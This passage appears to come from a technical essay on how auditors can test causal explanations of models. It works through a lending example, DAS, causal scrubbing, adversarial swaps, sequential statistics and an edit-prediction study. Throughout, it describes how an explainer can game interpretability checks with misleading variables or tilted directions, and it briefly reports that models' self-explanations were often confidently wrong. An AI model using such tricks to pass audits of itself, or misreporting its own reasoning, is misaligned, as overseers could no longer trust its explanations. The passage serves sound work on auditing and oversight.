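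W looks ambiguous from the start. For an applicant with no income, no savings and the wrong postcode, W is 0. Giving this applicant an income or changing the postcode would set W to 1, but the first change leads to refusal and the second to approval. The lender can answer that income should stay fixed while W changes. Dong considers this move for a total made of two parts and points out that intervening on the total with one part fixed is just intervening on the other part. Similarly, setting W with income fixed is just setting the postcode, so the checker can ask the lender to use the postcode instead.

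Some variables are ambiguous because people disagree about what they consist of. Dong's example is race, which some people define biologically and others socially, so "changing someone's race" could mean changing different things. "Qualifies for a loan" could be ambiguous in the same way if the lender counts postcode as part of qualifying and the auditor does not.

The criterion would exclude many useful variables if applied strictly. Ecologists find that ecosystems with more biodiversity tend to be more stable, but two habitats can have the same diversity and differ in how their species interact, which also affects stability. Dong would keep biodiversity as a cause when comparing ecosystems with similar interactions. Coarse variables are often easier to measure and reveal more general patterns, so Dong recommends dropping a coarse variable only when its ambiguity outweighs these advantages.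 The checker should make that judgement, because an explainer with something to hide will always say the ambiguity is acceptable.

### Natural variables

The philosopher David Lewis wanted to exclude artificial concepts altogether. On his account, the laws of nature belong to whichever description of the world best combines simplicity and information. Someone could make a description look extremely simple by inventing one word that covers all the facts, much as the single variable C contains the whole lending rule. As the philosopher Sider explains, Lewis therefore required every competing description to use only terms that refer to "perfectly natural" properties, which are roughly the fundamental ones.

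Incomes and postcodes are not fundamental, so a strict version of this rule excludes every explanation of the lending system. A looser version could accept any term that is well established in the relevant field. This would exclude W, which nobody has a word for, but it would also favour C over the honest explanation, because "qualifies for a loan" is ordinary banking language and M has no common name.

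Franklin-Hall considers requiring variables to be natural in order to exclude the long "red or food or tickling" variable, but she is wary of this rule. If we decide which variables are natural by looking at what scientists already use, the rule does little more than copy existing science. She sees one small advantage in it, which is that anyone who adopts it openly admits that interventionism needs an extra device for selecting variables. Rice adds that scientists cannot apply the rule, since it relies either on philosophers' intuitions or on a final theory of physics that nobody has.

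The philosopher Robert Batterman tried to base naturalness on scientific results instead. He argues that the fluctuation-dissipation theorem, a result about physical systems with many particles, gives reason to treat certain medium-scale quantities as natural. Rice replies that few sciences have such a theorem, and that biologists use the same modelling techniques where they have little hope of showing that their variables are natural. People who check neural networks also have little hope of showing this.

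### Variables that people can control

John Campbell, another philosopher, prefers variables that people can already manipulate, which he calls *control variables*. Franklin-Hall describes his example of changing someone's behaviour by talking to them. This is much easier than adjusting their neurons, which might explain why psychological explanations of behaviour often seem better than physical ones. *campbell's causal control criteria* (2009), a blogger's recollection of a talk by Campbell, compares a control variable to the volume knob on a radio and lists features such as a graded response, a complete mapping from causes to effects and no needless redundancy.

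This rule works quite well for an applicant. People can earn more, save more or move house, but they can't directly change whether they qualify for a loan. Changing income while keeping W fixed would require many applicants to change job and move house at the same time. The rule therefore counts against both C and W, but it also counts against M, because people can change M only through income or savings.

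Franklin-Hall objects that the rule makes good explanations depend on the tools people happen to have. It would leave astrophysicists without explanations, since they cannot manipulate stars. A defender could answer that the tools are not arbitrary, because physics explains why people can control the pressure of a gas but not the path of each molecule.

This defence does not work for neural networks, where a researcher can overwrite any activation or combination of activations. Every variable is then a control variable, including those in a lookup table, so the rule excludes nothing. The rule can also mislead an auditor who has access to only one of the lender's two postcode records. Only the copy in that record would be a control variable, and a ban on redundancy would give the auditor another reason to leave out the other copy.

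### Variables that happen to be available

Rice argues that scientists mostly choose variables that let them build a working model from the measurements, data, theories and mathematical techniques they have. Rice calls this constraint the "tyranny of availability", and all other criteria select from the variables it leaves. Rice concludes only that a successful model's variables are the best of those available and may not be the best overall.

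Availability often explains which variables researchers choose in neural network studies. For example, they usually use linear maps to search for variables, partly because such maps are easy to train. But availability is a poor reason to trust an explainer's choice, because the explainer may control what is available. If the lender's records contain only a "qualifies" flag and the final decision, C is the only variable an auditor can use, and the auditor should ask for better records before accepting it.

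### Separate cells

None of the rules so far depends on how an explanation's variables map onto the parts of the system. Constructive abstraction does, because it requires each high-level variable to have its own cell of low-level variables. The checker can then set one high-level variable without changing the low-level variables in the other cells.

Applied to the lender's original fields, this rule excludes W and the two overlapping lending criteria, but it admits C, whose single cell can contain everything. It also excludes an honest explanation from earlier, which describes a falling object by its two energies.

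The rule also leaves part of the system untested. In the definition that Zaghw and colleagues use, interventions set only the cells that belong to a high-level variable, so no test changes the cell of ignored variables. A staff override that is switched off for every applicant could be among the ignored variables and go unnoticed. The checker can address this by also setting the ignored variables and confirming that the decisions stay the same.

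### Re-encodings that preserve separate cells

The rule about separate cells is only as strict as the rule about re-encoding. W, for example, gets its own cell if the lender may re-encode the fields first. The theorem that Zaghw and colleagues published in October 2026 describes which re-encodings are safe for every constructive abstraction built on a given set of cells. A re-encoding T is safe in this sense exactly when it has the form

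$$T = \sigma \circ D, \qquad D = (D_1, D_2, \dots, D_k)$$

Here each D with a subscript is an invertible re-encoding of one cell's contents, and σ moves individual variables to new positions.

Such re-encodings are safe because setting a cell to a fixed value before the re-encoding corresponds to setting its new version to another fixed value, whatever the other cells contain. No other re-encoding is always safe. In the most detailed explanation that the cells allow, each high-level variable records the complete contents of one cell. After the re-encoding, the checker must therefore be able to recover each original cell from its new version alone, which is possible only if the re-encoding handled every cell separately.

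The lending system shows how much depends on the cells. Its three yes-or-no inputs have eight possible states, and there are 40,320 ways to re-encode eight states without losing information. The number that the theorem guarantees to be safe depends on how we group the inputs:

| Cells | Safe re-encodings | Is replacing Z with W safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Income; savings; postcode | 48 | No |
| Income and postcode together; savings | 144 | Yes |
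| All three together | 40,320 | Yes |

If income and postcode share a cell, the checker always sets both at once, so it doesn't matter whether the cell's second variable is Z or W. Explanations built on these cells couldn't separate the effects of income and postcode anyway. The theorem holds for all three groupings, so it gives no reason to prefer one. An explainer who chooses the cells therefore also chooses which re-encodings count as safe.

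The theorem also assumes that both models are free of randomness and that interventions set whole cells to fixed values.

The experiment by Zaghw and colleagues also took the cells as given. They generated artificial data from two pairs of hidden quantities and trained 11 autoencoders, networks that compress data into a few numbers and then reconstruct it. They used one as a reference and kept the four others that reconstructed the data accurately. They then worked out how to change one hidden quantity in the reference network and translated that edit into each of the other four. The edited outputs had errors of at most 0.012, not much higher than the 0.007 to 0.008 when the networks reconstructed their inputs without edits. This supports the idea that edits to whole cells can transfer between networks. But the researchers had built the right cells into the design by giving each autoencoder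 a separate branch for each pair of quantities.

How finely to divide the cells depends on what people want to do with the explanation. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) suggests that steering a model towards a concept may require finding only the group of dimensions that holds it, whereas editing a single piece of knowledge requires separating the individual elements. The auditor's question about postcode is closer to the editing case, so the postcode needs its own cell.

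Joshi and colleagues also explain why data may not be enough to separate two concepts. Some methods can recover concepts from pairs of texts that differ in a few ways, but none of these methods can tell sentiment from topic if the two always change together. A checker who wants separate cells for income and postcode therefore needs cases in which one changes without the other.

### Limits on the alignment map

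For neural networks, a checker can restrict the alignment map. The strictest rule allows no re-encoding, so every cell consists of whole neurons. One advantage is that the network's design fixes the neurons before anyone proposes an explanation. The rule excludes lookup tables and mixtures such as W, but also the correct explanation of the small network that rotated its two inputs by 20 degrees.

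A looser rule allows any invertible linear map. This excludes W, which is not a linear function of income and postcode, but the lender can use a linear substitute. Suppose the system stores A, B and Z as ordinary numbers and treats any postcode value above 0.5 as favoured. The lender keeps A and B but replaces Z with D = Z − A. Raising income from 0 to 1 while holding D fixed then also raises the postcode value by 1, which turns an unfavoured postcode into a favoured one.

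Swapping income between applicants now changes the decision in 20 of the 64 pairs, compared with 8 when the postcode stays fixed and 24 with W. The lender's trick works almost as well as before. One clue to the trick is that 16 of the swaps produce postcode values of −1 or 2, which no real applicant has.

Restricting the map to rotations, as the original version of DAS does, blocks this imitation because rotated axes stay at right angles to one another. If one axis measures income alone, moving along it cannot change the postcode. To game the check, the lender would have to tilt the income axis itself, and a tilted direction can still get a perfect score, as it did in the three-neuron network. Rotations also exclude some legitimate variables. If a network stores income and postcode in directions 60 degrees apart, no rotation can give each its own axis, and no linear map can isolate a variable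 that the network stores non-linearly.

None of these limits affects C, because the explainer still chooses how to compute each variable from its cell. If a rule allows only rotations but lets any function follow them, the lender can put all three inputs in one cell and compute C from them.

### Charging for complexity

The checker could penalize complicated maps instead of banning them. *Minimum description length*, a general method for doing this, adds the bits needed to write down a hypothesis to the bits needed to correct its errors, and selects the hypothesis with the lowest total. The explanations below make no errors on whole-cell tests in their chosen encoding, so only the bits needed to write them down matter. Suppose each row of a truth table takes one bit and naming the inputs takes none. M needs four rows because it depends on two yes-or-no inputs, and copying Z needs two rows.

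| Variables | Bits in the map | Bits in the equation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| M and Z | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| C | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| A, B and Z | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| A, B and W | 8 | 8 | 16 |

The total penalises W but does not separate C from the honest explanation, because C only moves the lending rule from the equation to the map. Counting only the bits in the equation would rank C first. If each bit in the map is weighted even slightly more than a bit in the equation, the honest explanation has the lowest total of the four. Giving the map more weight is reasonable because readers see the equation and may never look at the map.

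With two copies of the postcode, an explanation that lists them separately takes 16 bits, while the one-copy explanation takes 12. The checker should therefore compare bit counts only among explanations that have already passed the tests. Even then, an explanation that merges the two copies into a single variable also takes 12 bits and passes, so the comparison still favors it over the explanation that lists them separately, which would show a regulator that both need to be deleted.

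The main weakness of this method is that the number of bits needed depends on the description language. Sutter and colleagues' theorem allows an explainer to build a lookup table for a two-neuron layer. Written out in full, the table needs at least 56 bits for its 56 mixed pairs, far more than the 8 bits of the lending rule. But the explainer could replace the table with a short instruction to work out what the algorithm predicts and find activations that make the network agree. A language that includes "qualifies for a loan" as a basic term would also give C a short description. The checker has to fix the language first, which brings back part of the problem that naturalness was meant to solve.

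Researchers had a similar dispute about probes, because a powerful probe might compute a quantity itself instead of finding it in the activations. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed training the same probe on random labels as a control. If the probe also learns the random labels, it can memorise, so its success on the real labels shows less about the network. Tiago Pimentel and colleagues replied in 2020 that a probe is meant to estimate how much information the activations contain, and that the most accurate probe gives the best estimate, however complex it is. In the same year, Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed measuring description length, which reflects both the probe's accuracy and the effort needed to extract the quantity.

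These proposals address different questions, and none establishes how much complexity is too much. The argument for unlimited complexity is weaker for causal explanations, because activations can contain information that the network never uses. The random-label control carries over more easily. Running the same search on an untrained network serves a similar purpose and sets no fixed limit on complexity.

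### Who fixes the variables, and when

The checker can also impose a procedural rule that explainers must commit to their variables before seeing any test results. This stops them from trying many explanations and presenting the one that happens to pass. It doesn't rule out C, because a lender who already knows how the system works can commit to C before any tests are run. It also prevents honest researchers from using variables they discover during the analysis, unless they then test those variables on new data.

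Alternatively, the checker can choose the variables. An auditor who wants to know about postcodes can insist that the explanation include the postcode as a variable. This excludes C and W when the lender offers them without Z, and needs no theory of which variables are natural.

But if the checker chooses every variable, the explanation can only confirm or reject ideas the checker already has. Joshi and colleagues warn that a preference for human concepts may lead researchers to overlook important structure in a model, and suggest that people may sometimes need new words to describe what they find. It seems better for the checker to require only the variables that appear in the question and let the explainer propose the rest.

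### Disclosing what a pass depends on

Two papers from 2026 propose that researchers state the assumptions behind their causal claims. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, take the idea from economics, where researchers who claim that one thing causes another normally explain what would have to be true for their data to show it. They call these *identification assumptions*, and ask interpretability papers to do five things:

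1. State in the abstract whether the claim is causal.
2. Name the strategy that supports it.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each.
4. Test each core assumption, or state what would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed.

For DAS, one such assumption is that the optimiser has found a real match instead of a spurious one. Lin and Liu point out that a high interchange intervention accuracy does not test this, because a spurious match can produce the same score.

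Lin and Liu examined ten well-known papers and found that none had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some of them. Five used a score to support a causal claim without separating it from the assumptions, and three more did so with caveats. Two people then coded 30 papers and also found no such section, but this is weak evidence because they read only abstracts and basic details, which wouldn't be expected to include one. The coders also agreed on how to classify the disclosure of assumptions for only 57% of the papers. The ten papers are more informative, but Lin and Liu chose them deliberately, so they don't show how common the problem is.

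Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to specify the quantity they want to know, the interventions they used, and the explanations their evidence cannot distinguish. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they found that readers could take roughly half to mean more than the method supported. For example, a paper might refer to "the" circuit for a behaviour when its experiments showed only that a particular circuit could produce it.

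For C, the lender would have to disclose that every test set income, savings and postcode together, and that the results fit Y = M or Z equally well. An auditor who read this would see that nobody had tested the postcode by itself. Disclosure excludes no variables, so it rules out no honest explanations, but it depends on a candid explainer and an attentive reader. Lin and Liu consider the objection that such sections could become boilerplate. They suggest that reviewers look for real tests and a statement of what would prove the claim wrong.

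### Combining the rules

The table shows how each rule handles the three misleading explanations and what drawbacks the rule has. "Admits" means that the rule allows the variables, even if a later test would reject the explanation.

| Rule | C | W | One-copy explanation | Honest explanations at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent fixability | Admits | Admits | Depends on whether the copies can differ | Both copies, if they never differ |
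| Unambiguous effects | Excludes if the postcode question counts as an effect | Excludes unless income stays fixed | Excludes if Z₂ stands for "the postcode" | Useful totals and averages |
| Naturalness (loose version) | Admits | Excludes | Admits | M, and anything without an established name |
| Control variables | Excludes | Excludes | Admits | M, and anything people cannot manipulate |
| Availability | Depends on the records | Depends on the records | Depends on the records | Anything nobody has measured |
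| Separate cells, no re-encoding | Admits | Excludes | Admits | Variables that share neurons |
| Rotations only | Admits | Excludes, but allows tilted axes | Admits | Non-linear variables |
| Higher charge for the map | Ranks it lower | Ranks it lower | Ranks it higher | Duplicates listed separately |
| Early commitment | Admits | Admits | Admits | Variables discovered late |
| Postcode required by the checker | Excludes unless Z is added | Excludes unless Z is added | Admits if one field counts as the postcode | Few, if the list is short |
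| Disclosure | Admits, with a warning | Admits, with a warning | Admits, with a warning | None |

No rule about variables reliably excludes the one-copy explanation, because Z₂ is a valid variable. The mistake is in the equation, and the checker can expose it by switching on Z₁, the copy that is idle according to the explanation. For duplicates, the checker should rely on tests rather than rules that penalize redundancy.

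The checker does need a rule about variables to exclude C and W, and the least demanding effective choice combines two from the table. The checker requires a variable for each thing the question mentions, and every variable must have its own cell in the system's original fields. Once the postcode has its own cell, the lender cannot add C or W, because both need the postcode field. Any other variable has to come from income and savings. If the lender summarises these in one yes-or-no variable, only M and its opposite pass, as the count of rival explanations showed. The two rules therefore lead to the honest explanation, and nobody has to decide whether M is natural, simple or easy to control.

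An explanation simplifies less as it has to answer more questions. If an applicant also wants to know whether a higher income would help, income needs its own cell. The explanation then has to list A, B and Z separately, and no longer simplifies the system. A short list of required variables is therefore better than a long one, and disclosure can cover the questions that the checker left out.

Neural networks are harder because they have no labelled postcode field, but the checker can look for one by changing the input. The postcode's cell should change when only the postcode in the input changes, and stay roughly the same when only the income changes. W fails because it flips in all four pairs of applicants who differ only in income. The lookup table's coordinate also fails because it holds a different number for every applicant. Some cells that do represent the postcode will fail too, if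 they contain traces of income that later layers ignore, so the checker needs to allow some variation.

Within those limits, it makes sense to start with rotations, run the same search on an untrained network, and allow a more complex map only if it does much better on the trained network than on the untrained one. A misleading direction like the one in the three-neuron network can still pass, because it responds to the right input and needs only a rotation. To find it, the checker has to test the neurons that make it up.

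## Testing explanations on interventions their author did not choose

Rules about variables still allow some misleading explanations, so the checker also needs tests that the explainer could not prepare for. These tests can only catch an explanation that makes a wrong prediction somewhere. The three misleading explanations of the lending system are C ("qualifies for a loan"), W (which mixes income with the postcode) and the one-copy explanation (which treats one of two stored postcodes as idle), and they differ in whether they make such a prediction.

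### Swapping everything the explanation calls irrelevant

An ordinary interchange test swaps a variable that the explanation considers important. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a method that also tests what the explanation dismisses. Redwood, an AI safety organisation, derives the tests mechanically from the explanation:

1. The explainer says which part of the network holds each variable. Everything else counts as irrelevant.
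2. If a part holds a variable, the checker replaces its activations with those from a random input that gives the variable the same value.
3. If a part is irrelevant, the checker replaces its activations with those from any random input.
4. The checker makes all these replacements together, working back from the output, and measures the average *loss*, which is the network's error on its task.

If the explanation is right, the loss should barely change. Redwood reports the result on a scale where 100% is the loss of the untouched network and 0% is the loss when the correct answers are shuffled. The replacements come from real inputs because an "irrelevant" part is one that carries no useful information about the particular input. Setting the part to zero would instead test whether the network works without it.

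This method catches the one-copy explanation, Y = (A and B) or Z₂. The explanation leaves out Z₁ as irrelevant, so the checker fills it in from a random applicant. Under the explanation, three of the eight kinds of applicant should be refused, but half the time they receive a favoured Z₁ and get the loan. The replacements therefore change 18.75% of all decisions.

C passes, because the checker can only swap in another applicant with the same value of C, who always gets the same decision. The result for W depends on how the lender describes the system. If the lender says the original postcode field holds W, the checker fills that field from applicants with the same W, half of whom have the favoured postcode. This changes 37.5% of decisions. But Redwood lets explainers rewrite a system's computation as long as its outputs stay the same, and a lender who rewrites it to include W will pass.

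Redwood first applied the method to a small transformer that checks whether parentheses are balanced. Two partial versions of the explanation scored 88% and 84%, and the full, more specific version scored 72%. In a second network, the team studied *induction*, in which a model that has seen "A B" earlier predicts B after the next A. The standard explanation scored 35%, which rose to 86% after the team let information flow through additional routes.

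Those extra routes may well be real, but each one reduces what the checker can replace, so an explainer can raise the score by claiming less. C is the extreme case, with the whole system in one variable and no claim about what happens inside.

### When errors cancel out

Researchers who later tested causal scrubbing on small artificial systems found that some false explanations got perfect scores. One system adds up a list of numbers but mistakenly adds 2 to the total, so its error is always 2. The last number in each list is either 1 or −1, with equal probability. A false explanation treats this last number as irrelevant, so the checker replaces it at random:

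| True last number | Replacement | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | 2 |
| −1 | 1 | 4 |

The replacement corrects the system's mistake in a quarter of cases and doubles it in another quarter. The average error is still 2, so the explanation scores 100%.

The same thing can happen to an auditor. Suppose that only applicants with both income and savings repay their loans, and that the loss counts approvals of people who will default and refusals of people who would repay. The lender claims that the postcode is irrelevant and that Y = (A and B). The checker gives every applicant a random postcode:

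| Kinds of applicant | Mistakes normally | Average mistakes with random postcodes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 with income and savings | 0 | 0 |
| 3 others with the favoured postcode | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3 others without it | 0 | 1.5 |
| All 8 | 3 | 3 |

The lender's claim gets a perfect score even though the postcode determines the outcome for six of the eight kinds of applicant. Comparing each decision with the original one reveals the problem.

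The average has one advantage, which is that it smooths out some of the random noise networks produce. Someone who wants to know why a network performs well overall may not need that noise explained. But an auditor cares about individual decisions, so the case-by-case comparison is better here.

### Letting an opponent choose the swaps

Redwood Research proposes giving the explanation to an opponent, who can make it more specific in whatever way changes the result most. The added detail narrows the permitted replacements to a more damaging set. In a simpler version, the opponent picks the worst permitted replacement for each case.

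Both false explanations fail once an opponent chooses the interventions. In the addition example, the opponent always sets the last number to 1, which raises the average error from 2 to 3. In the lending example, the opponent gives everyone the favoured postcode, which raises the share of mistaken decisions from 37.5% to 75%.

The next table shows how many decisions change when the checker picks replacements at random and when an opponent picks the worst ones.

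| Explanation | Random replacements | Worst replacements |
|---|---|---|
| Honest explanation, with M and Z | 0% | 0% |
| C | 0% | 0% |
| W, placed in the original postcode field | 37.5% | 75% |
| W, after rewriting the system | 0% | 0% |
| One-copy explanation | 18.75% | 37.5% |

The opponent makes existing failures easier to see but finds nothing wrong with C or the rewritten W, because none of their permitted replacements changes a decision.

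This approach also has drawbacks. If five parts of a network can each take their activations from any of 10,000 inputs, there are 10²⁰ combinations for every case, so the opponent has to search and may miss the worst one. A worst-case score is also a poor measure of how wrong an explanation is, since a rare failure can score as badly as a widespread one. And the opponent may find an unnatural combination of activations that triggers a hidden pathway, and this would count against an honest explanation.

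Causal scrubbing also cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the data, and an opponent cannot fix this limit. If everyone in the favoured postcode also held an account with the lender, an explanation that called the postcode variable "existing customer" would pass.

One of the method's authors later wrote that its main contribution was a set of negative results, which led the team to abandon interpretability research. The author thinks that few researchers adopted the method partly because it makes explanations look bad, and that people who study the inside of models should instead measure how much their techniques help with practical tasks.

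### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

Geiger and colleagues argue that much of the value of a computational explanation comes from predicting what a system will do with inputs that nobody used to build the explanation. Failed predictions are also informative. If the child in their earlier example could compare shapes and faces but failed with arrows, we would conclude that the child's internal state represented sameness only within a limited range, and that the first test had not revealed this limit. Geiger and colleagues also worry that more powerful search methods may find variables that exist only for the inputs used in the search.

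In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether causal variables help with prediction. They used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and five tasks, including the earlier task of deciding whether a price lies between two bounds. They changed each task in two ways that should not affect the right answer, such as replacing dollars with lira, then tried to predict which questions the model would get right.

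Their best method first uses DAS to locate a variable on familiar inputs. It then copies the variable's activations from each new question into several familiar questions that the model answers correctly. The method predicts that the model will answer the new question correctly if the resulting outputs match those predicted by the high-level model.

The researchers scored each method by how often it ranked a random right answer above a random wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. The causal method was the best on 8 of the 10 changed tasks, and its average score was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. On the price task, a probe of the last word fragment in the question scored higher on familiar inputs, 0.955 to the causal method's 0.907. After the switch to lira, the probe fell to 0.627, while the causal method scored 0.856. On longer questions in a task about withholding knowledge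 of Harry Potter, the model's confidence in its answer scored 0.931, compared with 0.860 for the causal method.

A high IIA did not guarantee good predictions. Some variables in early layers had strong causal effects but predicted correctness poorly, perhaps because the model computes them easily whether or not it answers correctly. Huang and colleagues suggest that if two locations have similar IIA, researchers should prefer the one that predicts better. They took their high-level models from earlier work, so the experiment does not test whether prediction can distinguish between rival explanations that both score perfectly.

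In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) got much worse results with addition. In 2314 + 1253 = 3567, nothing carries into the tens column. If a network stores whether there is a carry as a variable, switching the carry on should change the answer to 3577. Dalton used a version of DAS to learn such interventions in a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, then tested them on 64 new pairs of problems.

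The interventions produced the whole predicted answer in 1.6% of cases (1 of 64) early in the model's training to follow instructions, and in 12.5% (8 of 64) after that training was complete. Copying activations directly, without learning which part to copy, never worked in a separate set of 64 pairs. Yet simple probes could decode the carries from the model's activations.

Dalton does not conclude that the model lacks a carry variable. The search may have been in the wrong place, the optimiser may have failed, or the model may store carries non-linearly. The test was also strict, because one wrong digit counted as a failure. Still, the results do not support the simple explanation that the network stores each carry where this method can find and change it.

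New inputs can show that the one-copy explanation is wrong in the lending system. If an applicant has moved house, the form and the credit file may contain different postcodes. The explanation is wrong about three of the eight kinds of applicant with mismatched records, namely those who have the favoured postcode only on the form and lack income, savings or both. C and W still give the right decision for every possible applicant, so new applicants cannot expose them.

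### Control networks and control labels

If an optimiser found the variables, a high score on new inputs may be partly due to the optimiser's power. The checker can measure this effect by repeating the search where there is nothing to find.

The untrained network described earlier is one such control. The other keeps the trained network but replaces the high-level model's predictions with arbitrary labels, like the random-label control for probes. *CausalGym* (2024), a benchmark of language tasks, adapts this kind of control to interventions. DAS performed well on the benchmark, and the control makes it fairer to compare DAS with other methods.

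The earlier lookup table for a two-neuron layer shows how arbitrary labels expose an overly flexible map. Because the explainer can choose separate activations for each of the 56 mixed pairs of applicants, the table can produce any labels for them. Its control score is therefore at least 56 out of 64, or 87.5%, compared with 100% for the real predictions. If we instead swap M in the lender's original fields, the map doesn't have this freedom, and random yes-or-no labels will match the results about half the time.

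Neither control catches C, W or the one-copy explanation, because none of the three depends on a flexible search. A trained network may also contain pathways that an untrained one lacks, and an optimiser could exploit them. A large gap between the real and control scores rules out one way of getting an undeserved pass, but the checker still has to test for others.

### Choosing tests as the results come in

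A checker who finds a failure will usually want to run more tests like it, and an ordinary average of the results then makes the explanation look worse than it is. The checker may also stop once the result seems clear, and stopping at a convenient moment can bias the average in the explanation's favor.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) offers a statistical method that allows both. The checker specifies a *target distribution*, which sets how much weight each kind of input and intervention gets. The method aims to estimate the average score under that distribution, whatever tests the checker runs.

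To allow early stopping, the method uses a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals, one after each test, with a set chance (for example, 95%) that all of them contain the true average. An ordinary interval's guarantee holds only for a number of tests fixed in advance. The stronger guarantee requires wider intervals. After 1,000 tests, the simplest confidence sequence in the paper extends 9.5 percentage points either side of the estimate, compared with 4.3 for the simplest ordinary interval.

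A more efficient version uses imaginary bets. For each possible value of the true average, the checker starts with one unit of money and bets that the results will differ from that value. If the value is correct, the money has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units, so the checker can rule out any value for which it does.

To allow a focus on failures, the method gives less weight to tests that the checker runs more often than the target distribution requires:

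$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} w_t\,Y_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{\Pi(i_t)}{q_t(i_t)}$$

Here Yₜ is the score on test t, Π(iₜ) is the probability of intervention iₜ under the target distribution, and qₜ(iₜ) is the checker's probability of choosing it. The checker must set qₜ before seeing the test's result, and must keep drawing some tests from the target distribution so that no weight becomes too large.

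For the one-copy explanation, 12 of the 64 swaps of Z₁ fail, so the true failure rate is 18.75%. Suppose the checker draws half the tests from all 64 swaps and half from the 12 that fail. About 59.4% of the tests will then fail. Weighting each failing swap by 0.316 brings the estimate back to 0.594 × 0.316, or about 18.8%.

Asiaee applied the method to simplified versions of a network that recognises handwritten digits. Each test copied some internal values from one image to another and compared the original network with the simplified one. The best simplified version agreed with the original in about 99% of tests when each value had a 10% chance of being copied, and in about 69% when the chance was 50%. The choice of target distribution mattered far more than the statistical error.

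Betting could also require far fewer tests. With the 10% setting, it needed 64 to establish that this version agreed with the original at least 90% of the time, while the simpler method needed 1,141. Adaptive sampling raised the 64 to 131, so it did not speed up the approval of a good explanation, but Asiaee found it more useful for discovering failures.

If the explainer submits several explanations, the checker should also divide the permitted error rate by their number, to allow for lucky passes.

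Asiaee acknowledges that the method reliably estimates a score but cannot show that the score measures the right thing. By itself, the method detects none of the three misleading explanations. If the target distribution contains only swaps of whole cells, the method will certify C.

### Judging explanations by edited prompts

Anthropic researchers and collaborators have built a test that starts from the behaviour of language models instead of their internal variables. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, judge an explanation by whether it helps someone predict the effects of editing a prompt. Their system, CHIVE, finds and tests suitable behaviours automatically:

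1. A model answers each prompt 30 times. Most of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots.
2. A second model looks for unexpected behaviour in the answers and writes a yes-or-no question that defines it.
3. An AI agent edits the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways, collects new answers each time, and measures how often the behaviour occurs.
4. A judge scores how well these experiments support the agent's explanation.

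In one case, Gemma 3 had to explain code with a function called randomNum(max, min). It gave the wrong range for the function's output in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30, so the original names had apparently misled the model.

The researchers rely only on the measured effects of the agent's edits and do not assume that its explanations are correct. They turn these effects into claims that an edit changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. The false claims are plausible because the agent selected each edit as worth trying. A model that is not shown the result describes each edit, so the wording cannot reveal the answer. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) keeps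 this safeguard in a later use of CHIVE, which produced about 5,000 edits as training data.

For Gemma 3, the process started with 4,714 prompts and ended with 1,294 claims, after the researchers removed edits that changed several things at once or whose effects they could not reproduce. They then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to estimate how likely each claim was to be true. In one condition it saw only the conversation, and in the others it could also use one of three tools that read Gemma's activations. The scoring is the same as in the study by Huang and colleagues, and guessing scores 0.5.

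| Information available | Score |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 |
| Conversation and a model that answers questions about activations | 0.810 |
| Conversation and a model that describes activations in words | 0.808 |
| Conversation and a sparse autoencoder | 0.812 |

None of the tools improved the predictions. Results were similar for a second target model and for two other predictors. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score, for example, fell from 0.793 to 0.654 when it used the verbal descriptions. Neither more tool calls nor an overnight automated search for better instructions helped.

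The tools' output usually included both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never identified one as the cause of the other. The verbal descriptions did so for only 3 of 479 true claims. They could also mislead the predictor, as in one conversation where Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals and chose the channel "xqc", copying it from the default setting of an unrelated tool. Because the descriptions mentioned famous streamers, the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

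The researchers did not test interventions on activations, because these would come close to running the experiment the predictor was supposed to predict. The result therefore does not show that causal consistency checks are useless for prediction. Most of the behaviours were also fairly simple. Anthropic uses similar tools in its safety reports for new models, often to study more complicated behaviour that nobody can check with a simple edit. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on such tools are only suggestive for now, and that these reports could usefully separate what researchers learned from a tool from what a reader could already see in the conversation.

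They also trained models to explain their own behaviour. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the confident, specific claims in them were often wrong. In a separate test, models trained to predict the effects of edits on themselves did no better than other models trained on the same data, so there was no sign that a model has special access to the causes of its own behaviour.

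Suppose predictors in the lending example know each applicant's decision and must say whether setting the postcode to 0 would change it. Without an explanation, their best strategy is to answer "yes" for everyone who was approved and "no" for everyone else, which is right for six of the eight kinds of applicant. Knowing C does not help, because C only repeats the decision. Predictors who know M and Z can answer correctly for all eight.

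Edits can also expose the one-copy explanation, but only if they change the postcode on the form without changing it in the credit file. If both copies came from the same form entry, every edit would change both, so the checker would have to alter one inside the system.

### Why W survives its own tests

Once the lender re-encodes the inputs as income, savings and W, the explanation passes all 64 swaps of any variable, so neither a random sample of these tests nor an opponent choosing among them will find a failure. Asiaee's simplest confidence sequence would certify an accuracy of at least 95% after 5,000 passes. More generally, if the consistency condition holds for every intervention on a list, no way of choosing from that list can produce a failure.

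The checker needs an intervention that is not on the list, such as changing an applicant's income in the lender's original fields while leaving the postcode unchanged. The explanation treats this intervention as changing income while holding W fixed, so it makes the wrong predictions described earlier.

The lender may ask to recalculate W from the edited application before making a prediction. The checker should refuse, because the explanation would then only have to give the right decision for a complete application, which C can also do. The prediction must start from the variables' values before the edit and use only the explanation's own equations to work out what changes.
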